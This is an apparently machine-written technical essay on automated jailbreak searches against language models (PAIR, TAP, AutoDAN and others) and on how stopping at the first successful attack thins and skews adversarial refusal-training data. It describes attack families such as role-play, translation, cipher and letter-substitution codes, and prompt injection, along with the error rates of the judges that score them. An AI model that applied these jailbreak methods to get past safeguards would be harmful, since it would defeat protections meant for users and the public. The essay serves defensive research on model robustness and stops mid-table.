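# Stopping red-teaming at the first successful attack: what it does to adversarial training data

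## How red-teaming supplies refusal training, and where it stops early

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile user does. Red-teamers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write inputs meant to make the model do something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. An input that gets past the refusals is called a jailbreak. Developers count jailbreaks to measure how vulnerable a model is, and use them as training data to teach the next version to refuse them.

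One working attack is enough to count a model as having failed on a request, and many automated red-teaming tools stop searching once they find one. Researchers sometimes use the output of these tools as training data. But a model may fail on the same request in several ways, and a search that stops at the first will miss the others.

### From a goal to a refusal

Red-teaming starts with a goal, which is one harmful behaviour that the red-teamer tries to elicit from the model. Researchers usually take their goals from a published list. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used the 100 goals of the benchmark JailbreakBench, which fall into ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. The red-teamer then makes attempts at each goal, where an attempt is one attack and the model's response to it. The attack can come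 from a person, a language model instructed to attack, or a model trained to attack. Trained attackers are prone to mode collapse, in which they repeat a few kinds of attack that work. Attacks that use the same method or exploit the same weakness form an attack family. Translating requests into another language is one family, and wrapping them in fiction is another.

A judge (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but it labelled 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard instead, a model built to classify content as safe or unsafe, because its false positive rate was only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That preference is sensible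 when the search stops at the first success, because a false positive ends the search and leaves a failed attempt as the only record of that goal. A missed jailbreak means more queries and perhaps the loss of a usable example.

The red-teamer stores the successful attack, and the developer pairs it with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, pairs each harmful prompt with one of 20 stock refusals, drawn at random so that the model does not overfit to a single phrasing. Its training set also includes two harmless prompts for each harmful one, to guard against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Refusal training means training a model on such data so that it declines harmful requests, including disguised ones. It is also adversarial training if the attacks in the data were found against the model itself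 or earlier versions of it.

In supervised refusal training, the model learns to imitate a complete written answer. In reinforcement learning, as *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the developer supplies the malicious prompt and rewards the model when its response is safe. An input classifier, by contrast, is a separate program that inspects prompts and blocks the harmful ones without changing the model's weights.

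In the last step, the developer tests the trained model by attacking it again. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the whole sequence in production. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, used it to generate prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model reads, to override its real ones), and trained GPT-5.6 on them. One family of attacks that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and found ordinary capabilities unaffected. By contrast, the model trained in *CHASE* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to produce the attacks, over-refuses harmless requests framed as fiction, games or role-play, the framings that dominate real jailbreaks.

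### What adversarial training tries to minimise

The standard definition of adversarial training comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An input x and its correct label y come from a distribution of data D. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S to x, such as any change too small for a person to notice. The loss L is high when the model gets the answer wrong. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches for the change that causes the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which looks for weights that minimize the average of those worst losses. If that average is close to zero,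 no attack in S will fool the model on that data, but attacks outside S still might.

Developers usually can't find the true worst-case attack, so they train on the strongest one their search finds. For images, Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to think this does little harm. They ran a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The resulting attacks were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. One strong attack per image could therefore substitute for the others in training, and networks trained this way did resist a wide range of gradient-based attacks.

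Language has no equally well-defined set S. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, treat a prompt as a trigger and aim to keep the model from producing harmful content, whatever the prompt. Their training loss therefore lowers the probability of the harmful response and raises the probability of a refusal. The prompts that might trigger a given response vary enormously, and Hu and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a complex, optimised attack string but still comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

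Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two averages. The population robust risk is the average worst-case loss over every input the model might receive. The empirical robust risk is the same average over the examples the developer has collected. Training can directly reduce only the empirical risk, in the hope that the population risk will fall too. This can go wrong in two ways. The collected examples may represent the full range of inputs badly, and the search may miss the worst change to each example. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on the second problem and neglected the first.

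With a stored set of attacks the gap is easy to write down. Call the goals g₁ to gₙ, let A(gᵢ) be the set of all attacks that someone could make in pursuit of goal gᵢ, and let aᵢ be the one attack that the red-teamer kept. Training on the stored attacks reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a_i)$$

while the developer would like to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a\in A(g_i)} L(\theta, a)$$

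Since aᵢ is one member of A(gᵢ), the upper quantity cannot exceed the lower one. It can fall to nearly zero while the lower one stays high, and a developer who watches only the training loss will not notice. Goals missing from the list widen the gap further.

How widely refusal training protects a model depends on coverage, the share of the model's weaknesses, by attack family and goal, that the collected data represents. It also depends on how far the model applies what it learns from one attack to others. If training on a single attack taught the model to refuse every other attack on the same goal, poor coverage would do no harm. Resistance to attack families and goals absent from the training data is called generalising robustness, and developers have reason to doubt that training produces much of it. Wallace and colleagues write that collections of attacks for reinforcement learning are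 limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Tests can also hide the problem. *CHASE* criticizes earlier work for typically training and evaluating on the same attack family. One of its examples is a defence both trained and tested on GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to assemble a string of characters. A good result on such a test shows that training worked on the attacks it included, but not whether the defence works against others.

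### The loop that ends at the first success

Chao and colleagues designed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the most widely copied of these searches. It uses one language model, the attacker, to attack another, the target. For a single goal, the loop runs as follows.

1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, with the goal and the record of its earlier attempts in view.
2. The target responds to that prompt alone, without the earlier attempts.
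3. The judge scores the prompt and response as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1, the algorithm returns the prompt and terminates. After a 0, it adds the attempt and its score to the record and goes back to step 1, unless it has reached its limit of rounds.

This practice, stop-at-first-success, ends the search on a goal at the first attempt judged successful and keeps only that attempt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such loops in parallel for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, for a maximum of 90 queries to the target. Successful searches rarely needed that many. Against Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safeguards, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals and averaged 10.0 queries per success, leaving about 80 of the 90 unused. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 48% of goals and averaged 23.7 queries per success.

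The adversarial training objective requires the attack with the highest loss, but PAIR's attacker only has to find a prompt that the judge scores as 1. Once it finds one, the procedure doesn't search for a more damaging prompt or one that works by different means.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) builds on PAIR and keeps its stopping rule. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluating model removes the variations that no longer pursue the goal, the target responds to the rest, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a success, and TAP ends the search and returns the first prompt that gets one. If none does, it keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to a depth of ten. A full round can hold 40 candidates. Because TAP checks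 for success after each query, it never sends the target the candidates that come after the first success, although some of them might also have worked.

TAP finds its one success with fewer queries than PAIR. In Mehrotra and colleagues' own comparison, it broke GPT-4 on 90% of goals with 28.8 queries on average, against 60% and 39.6 for PAIR. They also suggest using methods like theirs to automate the writing of harmful prompts for safety training. *CHASE* does something close to this. It trains one defender on attacks collected from PAIR and another on the output of its own trained attacker, with the same training procedure for both. So the output of a loop built to score attacks does end up as training data.

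These loops are still in use. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) compared a new attack with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, and kept the original early-stopping rule for each of the older methods. PAIR stopped at a judge's score of 10, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of strategies learned beforehand, stopped at 8.5. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) used PAIR to refine the attack prompts that a model had written from 45 sets of red-teaming instructions.

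Tan and colleagues' method scores each response between 0 and 1 and stops at the first to reach 0.7. They used recorded searches against five open models to estimate how other thresholds would have performed. At 0.5, the method succeeded on 83.2% of goals and used 6.7 queries per goal. At 0.7 it succeeded on 87.8% with 8.9 queries, and at 0.8 on 90.6% with 13.0. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the number of queries to 22.3 without adding any successes. They chose 0.7 as a good compromise, which it is for an attacker who needs to limit queries. A higher threshold makes the search continue until it finds a better prompt, but the search returns only one prompt at any threshold. Tan and colleagues did not train a model on the results, so their figures don't show which threshold is better for a developer collecting training data.

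### The same rule with human writers

People used a similar rule before jailbreaks existed. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) hired crowdworkers to fool models at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker wrote a statement to fit a given passage and target label, then saw the probability the model gave each label. The worker kept writing new statements until the model chose the wrong label or the tries ran out, after five in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Workers made 5.7 tries on average, with a median of three.

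Nie and colleagues kept the failed attempts. They put statements that the model had labelled correctly into the training set alongside the ones that fooled it, and limited the development and test sets to errors that other people had verified. The model erred on 18.5% of all the statements collected, so most attempts failed. Verified errors made up only 9.5% of the total, so about half of the apparent successes that ended a job were doubtful, often perhaps because the writer's label was wrong rather than the model's. The same problem arises when a language-model judge counts a harmless response as a jailbreak.

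The failed tries were poor substitutes for successes, so keeping more of what a search produces is not the same as finding more successes. When Nie and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each kind, verified errors were much more valuable than unverified examples, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance.

In a later project, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), each worker wrote ten statements for a single passage, whether or not the model had already erred, and earned a bonus for every verified statement that fooled it. The paper explains that ten tries let workers understand the model's behaviour better and led in practice to more difficult examples. A worker who has just found a weakness is well placed to look for another, but the rule in *Adversarial NLI* ends the job at that point.

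### Why searches stop there

The reason lies mostly in how researchers keep score. The usual measure is the attack success rate, and as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the name misleads. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, when it generally means the share of goals on which an attack succeeds. A common version counts a goal as met if at least one of K attempts works. When each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability of meeting the goal is

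$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If p is only 1% and K is 392, the number of attempts in one real study, this comes to 98%. The effect is large enough to make a crude attack look sophisticated. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 undisguised requests, sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model.

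Under this way of counting, a second success on the same goal adds nothing to the score. Further attempts even make the attack look worse, because papers on automated attacks also report how many queries each method needs, and every attempt after the first success raises that number. A researcher who wants to show off an attack therefore has reason to stop at the first success. So does a tester who only needs to prove that a model can fail, since one example is enough.

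Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance on every attempt, independently of the others, and a limit of 90 attempts per goal. Stopping at the first success takes ten attempts on average. Using all 90 yields nine successes on average. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, above 99.9%, and the published result would not reveal that one procedure had gathered nine times as many working attacks as the other. (In PAIR the attempts within a loop are not independent, because the attacker learns from its failures, but the score ignores the extra successes in just the same way.)

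Other ways of counting would reward a longer search. OpenAI reports how GPT-Red's success has fallen from one model to the next by averaging over all of the attacker's attempts, so every success and failure changes the figure. Wallace and colleagues, writing about the same system, use the more common definition in their study of query budgets, which counts an evaluation instance as a success if at least one attack on it succeeds.

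### Three decisions in one rule

Stop-at-first-success sounds like a single choice, but it bundles three, and a red-teamer can make each of them separately.

The stopping rule is the condition that ends the search for attacks on a given goal. It can be the first success, as in PAIR, a fixed number of attempts, or a condition that depends on what the search has found recently.

The amount of training data also depends on the retention rule, which decides which successes are kept. Hu and colleagues chose theirs independently of their stopping rule. For each of 100 goals, they had a model generate 1,000 candidate prompts, tried every one on the target, scored the responses and kept the 16 best, which gave 1,600 training prompts. A long search can also add very little to the training data, as when GPT-Red submits one final attack and the training procedure discards its intermediate attempts.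 *Adversarial NLI* used a short search and put nearly everything from it into the training set. A developer who blames early stopping for a lack of data should therefore also check whether the retention rule discarded additional successes.

The remaining decision is where to use the queries saved by stopping early. It is the easiest to overlook because a benchmark has a fixed list of goals, and its unused queries simply stay unused. A developer collecting training data has a query budget, the total number of attempts the red-teamer can make, and can use queries left over from one goal on another. Suppose the same attacker, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, has 9,000 queries. If it makes 90 attempts at each of 100 goals, it can expect about 900 successes, nine for each goal. If it instead moves to a new goal after each success, it can still expect about 900 successes, each for a different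 goal. Stopping early then loses no successes and spreads them across more goals, which might even make for better training data. But if the red-teamer has only 100 goals and does not return to them, the search ends with 100 successes and about 8,000 queries left over.

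## Which successes the stopping rule leaves out

The 8,000 unused queries in that example would have produced about 800 more successes. If those were all versions of the same trick, the developer has probably lost little, but if they included attack families absent from the first 100 successes, the training data has gaps that a longer search would have filled. Splitting the attacker's chance of success by family shows which case to expect. The outcome also depends on the order in which the attacker tries its methods, how much the goals differ in difficulty, and how often the judge is wrong.

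### Case 1: every attempt has the same chances

Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding through role-play, a 4% chance through translation and a 1% chance through a cipher, and fails the other 75% of the time. These numbers are invented. Attempts are independent, and all goals are equally vulnerable. Write $p_f$ for the chance of success through family f, and p for the total chance, 0.25. For the first success to come on attempt t through family f, t − 1 attempts must fail and the next must succeed in that way. Adding up the probabilities for every possible t gives

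$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{t-1}\,p_f=\frac{p_f}{p}$$

The first success is therefore a role-play attack 80% of the time, a translation 16% of the time and a cipher 4% of the time. Finding it takes an average of 1/p = 4 attempts.

In this case, every attempt has the same chances as the one before, so a longer search would find the attack families in the same proportions. Role-play would still make up four fifths of the successes, so stopping early does not tilt the data toward it.

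The number of successes also follows a simple rule, which mathematicians call Wald's identity. As long as the red-teamer decides whether to continue using only the attempts already made, the expected number of successes from a family is

$$p_f\times(\text{expected number of attempts})$$

The stopping rule affects how many successes each attack family yields only by changing the number of attempts. With 4,000 queries, a red-teamer can expect 800 successes from role-play, 160 from translation and 40 from ciphers, whether they make 40 attempts at each of 100 goals or work through about 1,000 goals, dropping each after its first success. So for the same number of queries, stopping early doesn't reduce the expected successes from any family, provided that the developer can supply the extra goals and that they are as vulnerable as the first hundred.

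With a fixed list of 100 goals, the search ends after about 400 queries and yields 80 role-play attacks, 16 translations and 4 ciphers. Every family shrinks by 90%, but there may be too few ciphers for the model to learn from, or none. If the list has only 20 goals, the chance of finding no cipher attack is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Making forty attempts at each goal would reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

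Stopping at the first success also reduces coverage. A hundred goals and three attack families make 300 combinations, and a red-teamer who keeps one attack per goal can cover at most 100 of them. Making 40 attempts per goal, without stopping at a success, would cover about 214 on average: practically all of the 100 role-play combinations, 80 of the translation combinations and 33 of the cipher combinations.

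These calculations assume independent attempts and identical goals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that such calculations may not describe attackers that adapt. They add that putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts generally gives the wrong answer when requests differ in difficulty.

### Case 2: the attacker tries its best method first

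When the most effective method is known, it makes sense for an attacker to try it first. Suppose an attacker makes up to five role-play attempts at a goal, each with a 20% chance of success, and then up to five translation attempts, each with a 4% chance.

A red-teamer who always makes all ten attempts finds at least one working translation among the five tried on 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5% of goals. One who stops at the first success tries translations only when all five role-play attempts have failed, which happens on 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of goals, and therefore finds a working translation on only 0.328 × 0.185 = 6.0% of goals.

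Stopping also cuts the expected number of queries per goal from 10 to 4.87. This total consists of (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2 = 3.36 role-play attempts and 0.328 × (1 − 0.96⁵)/0.04 = 1.51 translation attempts.

| | Stopping at the first success | Making all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per goal | 4.87 | 10 |
| Goals with a working translation | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Translation successes per query | 0.012 | 0.020 |
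| Role-play successes per query | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| All successes per query | 0.150 | 0.120 |

In this example, an unlimited supply of goals doesn't make up for stopping early. With 1,000 queries, a red-teamer who stops early gets through about 205 goals and collects 138 role-play attacks and 12 translations. One who makes every attempt gets through 100 goals and collects 100 role-play attacks and 20 translations. Stopping early yields more successes in total, which is what a red-teamer would probably look at, but fewer translations, which the data most lacks. Because each new goal starts again with role-play, only 31% of the queries go to translations, rather than the half they get when every attempt is made.

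The fixed order causes this. If the attacker chose between role-play and translation at random on every attempt, half the queries would go to translations no matter when each search ended, and the yield would return to 0.020 per query. PAIR is closer to random choice than to a fixed order, because its parallel streams use three different sets of instructions for the attacker: role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. When Chao and colleagues ran each set separately against Vicuna, role-play alone broke 82 goals, compared with 88 for the full method. The other two sets therefore add little to the attack success rate, but a developer can't dismiss them, because the 82 goals that fell to role-play may also be vulnerable to the other approaches.

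Published results on a real attack show how much order can matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of an attack called bijection learning on each of 100 goals, against the open model Mistral-7B. The attack teaches the target a substitution code through worked examples, then sends the harmful request in that code. In six versions the code left every letter unchanged, so the request arrived in plain text. Those six were by far the most effective, and at least one of them worked on 95 of the goals.

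If a red-teamer had run those six first and stopped on each goal at the first success, only five goals would have remained for the versions with a real code. The training data would then have held at most five coded attacks, and a developer who saw only those might reasonably have concluded that codes were a minor weakness in this model. Maple and colleagues ran everything, and their figures add up to 180 successes with real codes. The versions that changed eight letters succeeded on 42 goals by themselves.

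### Case 3: easy goals and hard ones

Real attack goals differ greatly in difficulty. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. TAP, a tree-search attack, succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 13.9% of requests about ethical and social harms, such as hate speech, but only 1.1% of those about cybersecurity.

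The best argument for stopping at the first success is that it reduces the effect of differences like these on the training data. Suppose one goal has a 50% chance of success per attempt, another has a 2% chance, and each gets up to 40 attempts. A red-teamer who makes every attempt and keeps every success can expect 20 attacks for the easy goal and 0.8 for the hard one, so the training data would consist almost entirely of attacks for the easy goal. If the red-teamer stops at the first success, the easy goal contributes one attack and the hard one contributes 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55 on average. This reduces the ratio from 25:1 to less than 2:1.

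The example also shows why Nguyen and colleagues warn against averaging. The average chance of success per attempt is 26%, and at that rate 40 attempts would almost certainly break both goals. But the actual expected share of goals broken is 78%.

The balance comes mostly from keeping only one success per goal. A red-teamer who made all 80 attempts and then kept one success per goal would also end up with an average of 1 example for the easy goal and 0.55 for the hard one. Stopping early gives the same result with about 30 queries on average, 2 for the easy goal and 28 for the hard one. If the red-teamer spends the queries saved on the easy goal on the hard one, the chance of breaking the hard goal rises from 55% to 79%. But the single example for the easy goal can't represent several attack families. If that goal is vulnerable to both role-play and translation, one of them will be missing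 from the data.

### When the judge is wrong

So far every accepted attack has been a real one. Let p be the true chance of success on an attempt, f the judge's false-positive rate and s the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The share of accepted attacks that are spurious is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{s\,p+f(1-p)}$$

If a judge recognises every real success and wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the spurious share of the attacks it accepts is about 4% (0.008/0.208) when the true success rate is 20%, and 33% (0.0098/0.0298) when it is 2%. The share rises because the harder goal yields far fewer real successes, while the judge's error rates stay the same. At the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured for Llama Guard (7% false positives and 47% of real jailbreaks missed), the spurious share would be 35% when true success is 20%, and 87% when it is 2%.

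This weakens the argument from Case 3, because stopping early gives more weight to hard goals, which also have the most spurious attacks. With the 1% judge and the two goals above, about 3% of the attacks from the full search are spurious, compared with 14% when the search stops at the first success. False positives also end the search on the hard goal early, which lowers the chance of finding a real attack for that goal from 55% to 47%.

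Searching for longer doesn't reduce the share of spurious attacks in the data, because each accepted attack on the hard goal has the same 33% chance of being spurious, whether it is the first or the tenth. A longer search also gives the judge more chances to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would report a success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts per goal, even if none had worked.

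*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several judged successes per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps in deciding whether a model is vulnerable. About a third of the accepted attacks on the hard goal are spurious, so if the judge's errors are independent, the chance that three accepted attacks are all spurious is only 3.6%. But collecting more successes helps less with training data, because about a third of the stored attacks on that goal would still be spurious.

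It helps to test each accepted attack again by sending the same prompt to the target and judging the new response. If real attacks work every time and the judge's mistakes are independent, a second test reduces the spurious share on the hard goal from 33% to about 0.5%. Retesting adds few queries, since the judge accepts only about 3% of attempts. If real attacks work only half the time on a second try, the second test discards half of them, but the spurious share among the remaining attacks is only 1%.

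The weak point is the assumption of independence. A judge that misreads a certain kind of response will probably misread it again. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The responses came from five kinds of attack on four open models. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the other way round, but responses also became scarcer toward the harmful end of the rating scale, which fits the counts.)

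Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some goals they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on responses that all the others had misjudged. Developers should therefore have people read at least a sample of the accepted attacks, especially those on goals where few attempts succeed.

Franco's study shows how often a search can end on a doubtful success. One model scored responses during the attack, and a panel of five models from different companies later reviewed every response it had flagged. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four panel members agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged responses, depending on the attack and the target. The lowest figure was for PAIR against Opus 4.8. Franco had set PAIR to stop on success, so most of the responses that could end a search there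 failed the panel's review.

Reviewing the records afterwards can remove a spurious attack, but it can't supply the attempts the red-teamer would have made if the judge had not wrongly counted that attack as a success. A developer who plans to apply a stricter judge later should therefore let the search continue past the first response the initial judge accepts.

### When successes arrive

If successes came at a steady rate, a search with three times as many attempts would find three times as many. Several studies suggest that they come early instead. In Franco's tests of TAP against Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step of the search. Against Fable 5.1, the first step produced 364 of 670. Franco concludes that further steps bring the attacker diminishing returns. (The 477 must include some that the panel rejected, since it confirmed only 393 TAP jailbreaks of Fable 5.)

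However, each step of TAP can send the target several prompts. Franco let the attacker write three variations of each prompt, kept the four best prompts after each step, and allowed three steps. If the search starts from one prompt, as in the design by Mehrotra and colleagues, the first step sends the target up to 3 prompts, the second up to 9 and the third up to 12. So about half of the successes came from the first step, which accounts for an eighth of the possible prompts. A rough estimate that ignores pruning puts the success rate per prompt at 1.05% for the first step and 0.14% for the later ones.

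This steep fall doesn't prove that the attacker's later prompts were worse. Easy goals tend to leave the search early because an attack on them succeeds sooner, so the goals that remain are harder on average. If a list contained equal numbers of the two kinds of goal in Case 3, with success chances of 50% and 2%, the success rate on the first attempt would be 26%. Among the goals still unbroken, it would be 18% on the second attempt and 12% on the third, even though the chance for each goal had not changed. Some of the decline in Franco's data must come from this sorting, but the published counts don't show how much.

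Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, compared two attackers over a longer search. They extended PAIR from its usual 3 iterations to 15 and ran it on 50 goals against Llama-2-7B. Only two of its successes (11%) came after the third iteration, compared with 37% for their own method, which they also ran for 15 iterations on the same target. Their method measures how likely the target is to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is" and uses this to guide the next prompts, so even a refusal shows whether the attack is getting closer. PAIR learns only from the text of the refusal, and Sabbaghi and colleagues observed that after a few refusals it tends to drift from the original goal.

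The percentage for PAIR is based on only two goals, so it could easily have been twice as high or zero. The new method also sends 16 prompts per iteration, so a success in the first three iterations, which counts as early, may have taken as many as 48 queries. Still, the gap between the attackers is wide enough to suggest that a lack of late successes can result from the attacker's limitations. The target model also matters. Against Llama-3-8B-RR, a model with extra training against jailbreaks, 57% of the new method's successes came after the third iteration.

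Chao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran PAIR for up to 12 rounds per stream. Successes were most likely on the first or second query. In runs of more than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found diminishing returns even without a search, from repeatedly sampling responses to the same prompts.

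Maple and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They ran PAIR as a single stream, with one prompt per round. Using the instructions based on authority, it broke 24% of goals on Mistral-7B after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. Each round broke nearly the same number of new goals even though fewer remained, so the success rate on the remaining goals rose from 24% to 30% and then to 42%. The attacker's revisions were clearly working in this setting.

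Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different units. Three rounds of a single stream are three prompts, and TAP can send at least that many in its first step. Successes that look evenly spread in Maple and colleagues' experiment would therefore all count as immediate in Franco's. A developer who reads that successes come "in the first step or two" needs to know how many prompts that means before setting a limit.

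These measurements don't cover what happens after the first successful attack on a goal. They show when a red-teamer should give up on a goal if no attack has succeeded yet, which for PAIR seems to be fairly soon. If the second attempt at a goal succeeds, many other attacks might also work, but a search that stops there won't find them.

### Whether later successes are different attacks

A later success may exploit the same weakness as an earlier one, or even use the same prompt. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues sampled Llama 2's responses to undisguised requests many times. With one response per request, none of their 50 requests succeeded. With 100 responses per request, a judge model counted half of the requests as broken, while one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%. All of these successes came from the same wording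 that had failed before. In a training set that pairs prompts with refusals, the extra successes on a request would therefore be duplicates.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured how many different successes a search can find. It gave each method 30 attempts per goal and recorded how often the method found at least one distinct success, at least two, and so on up to five. Two attacks counted as distinct if a program that compares sentence meanings scored their similarity below 0.75. The paper reports the average of the five rates. Five times that average is the expected number of distinct successes per goal, counting at most five for each goal.

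Against Vicuna-7B, PAIR broke 94.3% of goals when one success was enough. Its average over the five rates was 59.5%, or about three distinct successes per goal, so stopping at the first would have missed about two. Against GPT-4, PAIR's average was 44.9%, or a little over two successes per goal. The paper's own method, WildTeaming, builds each attempt from a new selection of tactics found in real users' chats. On Vicuna-7B, it broke 93.1% of goals when one success was enough, slightly fewer than PAIR, but it found about 4.4 distinct successes per goal.

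AutoDAN, which produces attacks by recombining and mutating human-written jailbreaks, succeeded on 89.3% of goals on the same model. Its average over the five rates was 19.4%. A method that found exactly one distinct attack for every goal would get 20%, so AutoDAN almost never found a second. Its successes on a goal were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.97. Stopping AutoDAN at its first success therefore loses almost nothing, unless the red-teamer can make it change its approach.

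The similarity score only loosely tracks attack families. Two role-plays with different plots could count as distinct even if they exploit the same weakness, so three distinct successes may still belong to one family. *WildTeaming at Scale* also counted the tactics that appeared in each method's successes across all goals. On Vicuna-7B, it found 27 for PAIR and 55 for WildTeaming, so PAIR's attacks were more varied than a single example per goal could show, but they used fewer tactics than worked on the model.

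Maple and colleagues come closer to counting by family, because they ran each of PAIR's three sets of instructions separately on the same 100 goals. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, role-play had succeeded on 53 goals, logical appeal on 55 and authority on 69, for a total of 177 successes. At least one of the three worked on 88 goals, so a red-teamer who kept only one attack per goal would have kept 88 successes and lost 89, each written under different instructions from the one kept for that goal. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the three sets had 200 successes across 93 goals.

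Maple and colleagues infer that the instructions complement each other because together they break many more goals than the best one does alone, but that doesn't quite follow from their results. If every goal were equally vulnerable and the three runs were independent, at least one run would succeed on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93% of goals, slightly more than the 88% they observed. Running the authority instructions three times might have broken just as many goals, but they didn't test this.

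## What more successes per goal add to training

The 89 extra successes in Maple and colleagues' experiment are worth having only if a model can learn something from them that it wouldn't from one success per goal. Maple and colleagues didn't train a model, so their results can't settle this. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing it, by training copies of the same model on different numbers of attacks per goal, from 1 to 16.

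### Sixteen prompts per goal instead of one

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate attacks. Most language models write from left to right, which suits them to answering a prompt but not to working backwards from an answer to the prompts that might have produced it. A diffusion language model can fill in a gap anywhere in a text. Hu and colleagues gave one such model, LLaDA, a response that complied with a harmful request and had it fill in the missing prompt. They produced their 1,000 candidate prompts for each goal this way and kept those that drew the most harmful responses from the target model.

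Training also includes a search for stronger attacks. Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. For each stored prompt, Hu and colleagues changed these numbers in 20 steps to make the harmful response more likely, then adjusted the model's weights so that it would refuse anyway. This search is for the worst case close to each prompt, so the range of inputs that training covers depends on how varied the prompts are.

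All the models received the same number of weight updates, so a model with one prompt per goal trained on each prompt about sixteen times as often as a model with sixteen per goal. Any difference between the two should come from the variety of the prompts rather than the amount of training.

When Llama3-8B was trained on one prompt per goal, the strongest attack in the tests still succeeded on 54% of goals. With 16 prompts per goal, it succeeded on 22%, an average drop of eight percentage points for each doubling. The models complied with around 40% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, however many prompts they had trained on, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more in general.

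Extra prompts helped much less if they didn't work. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 worst of the 1,000 prompts for each goal. These prompts failed to draw out the harmful response even before adversarial training. The resulting model resisted the strongest attack on 39% of goals, compared with 46% for the model trained on the single best prompt and 78% for the one trained on the 16 best. The single best prompt therefore helped more than the 16 worst, much as verified errors had helped more than failed attempts in *Adversarial NLI*.

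### Which attacks the extra prompts stopped

The strongest attack in these tests, inpainting, also uses prompts from a diffusion language model. It can try 1,024 of them, and a goal counts as broken if any one works. The test goals came from a different benchmark than the training goals, but the attack resembles the generator that supplied the training data. Hu and colleagues' results for other attacks on Llama3-8B show how much this resemblance matters.

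| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
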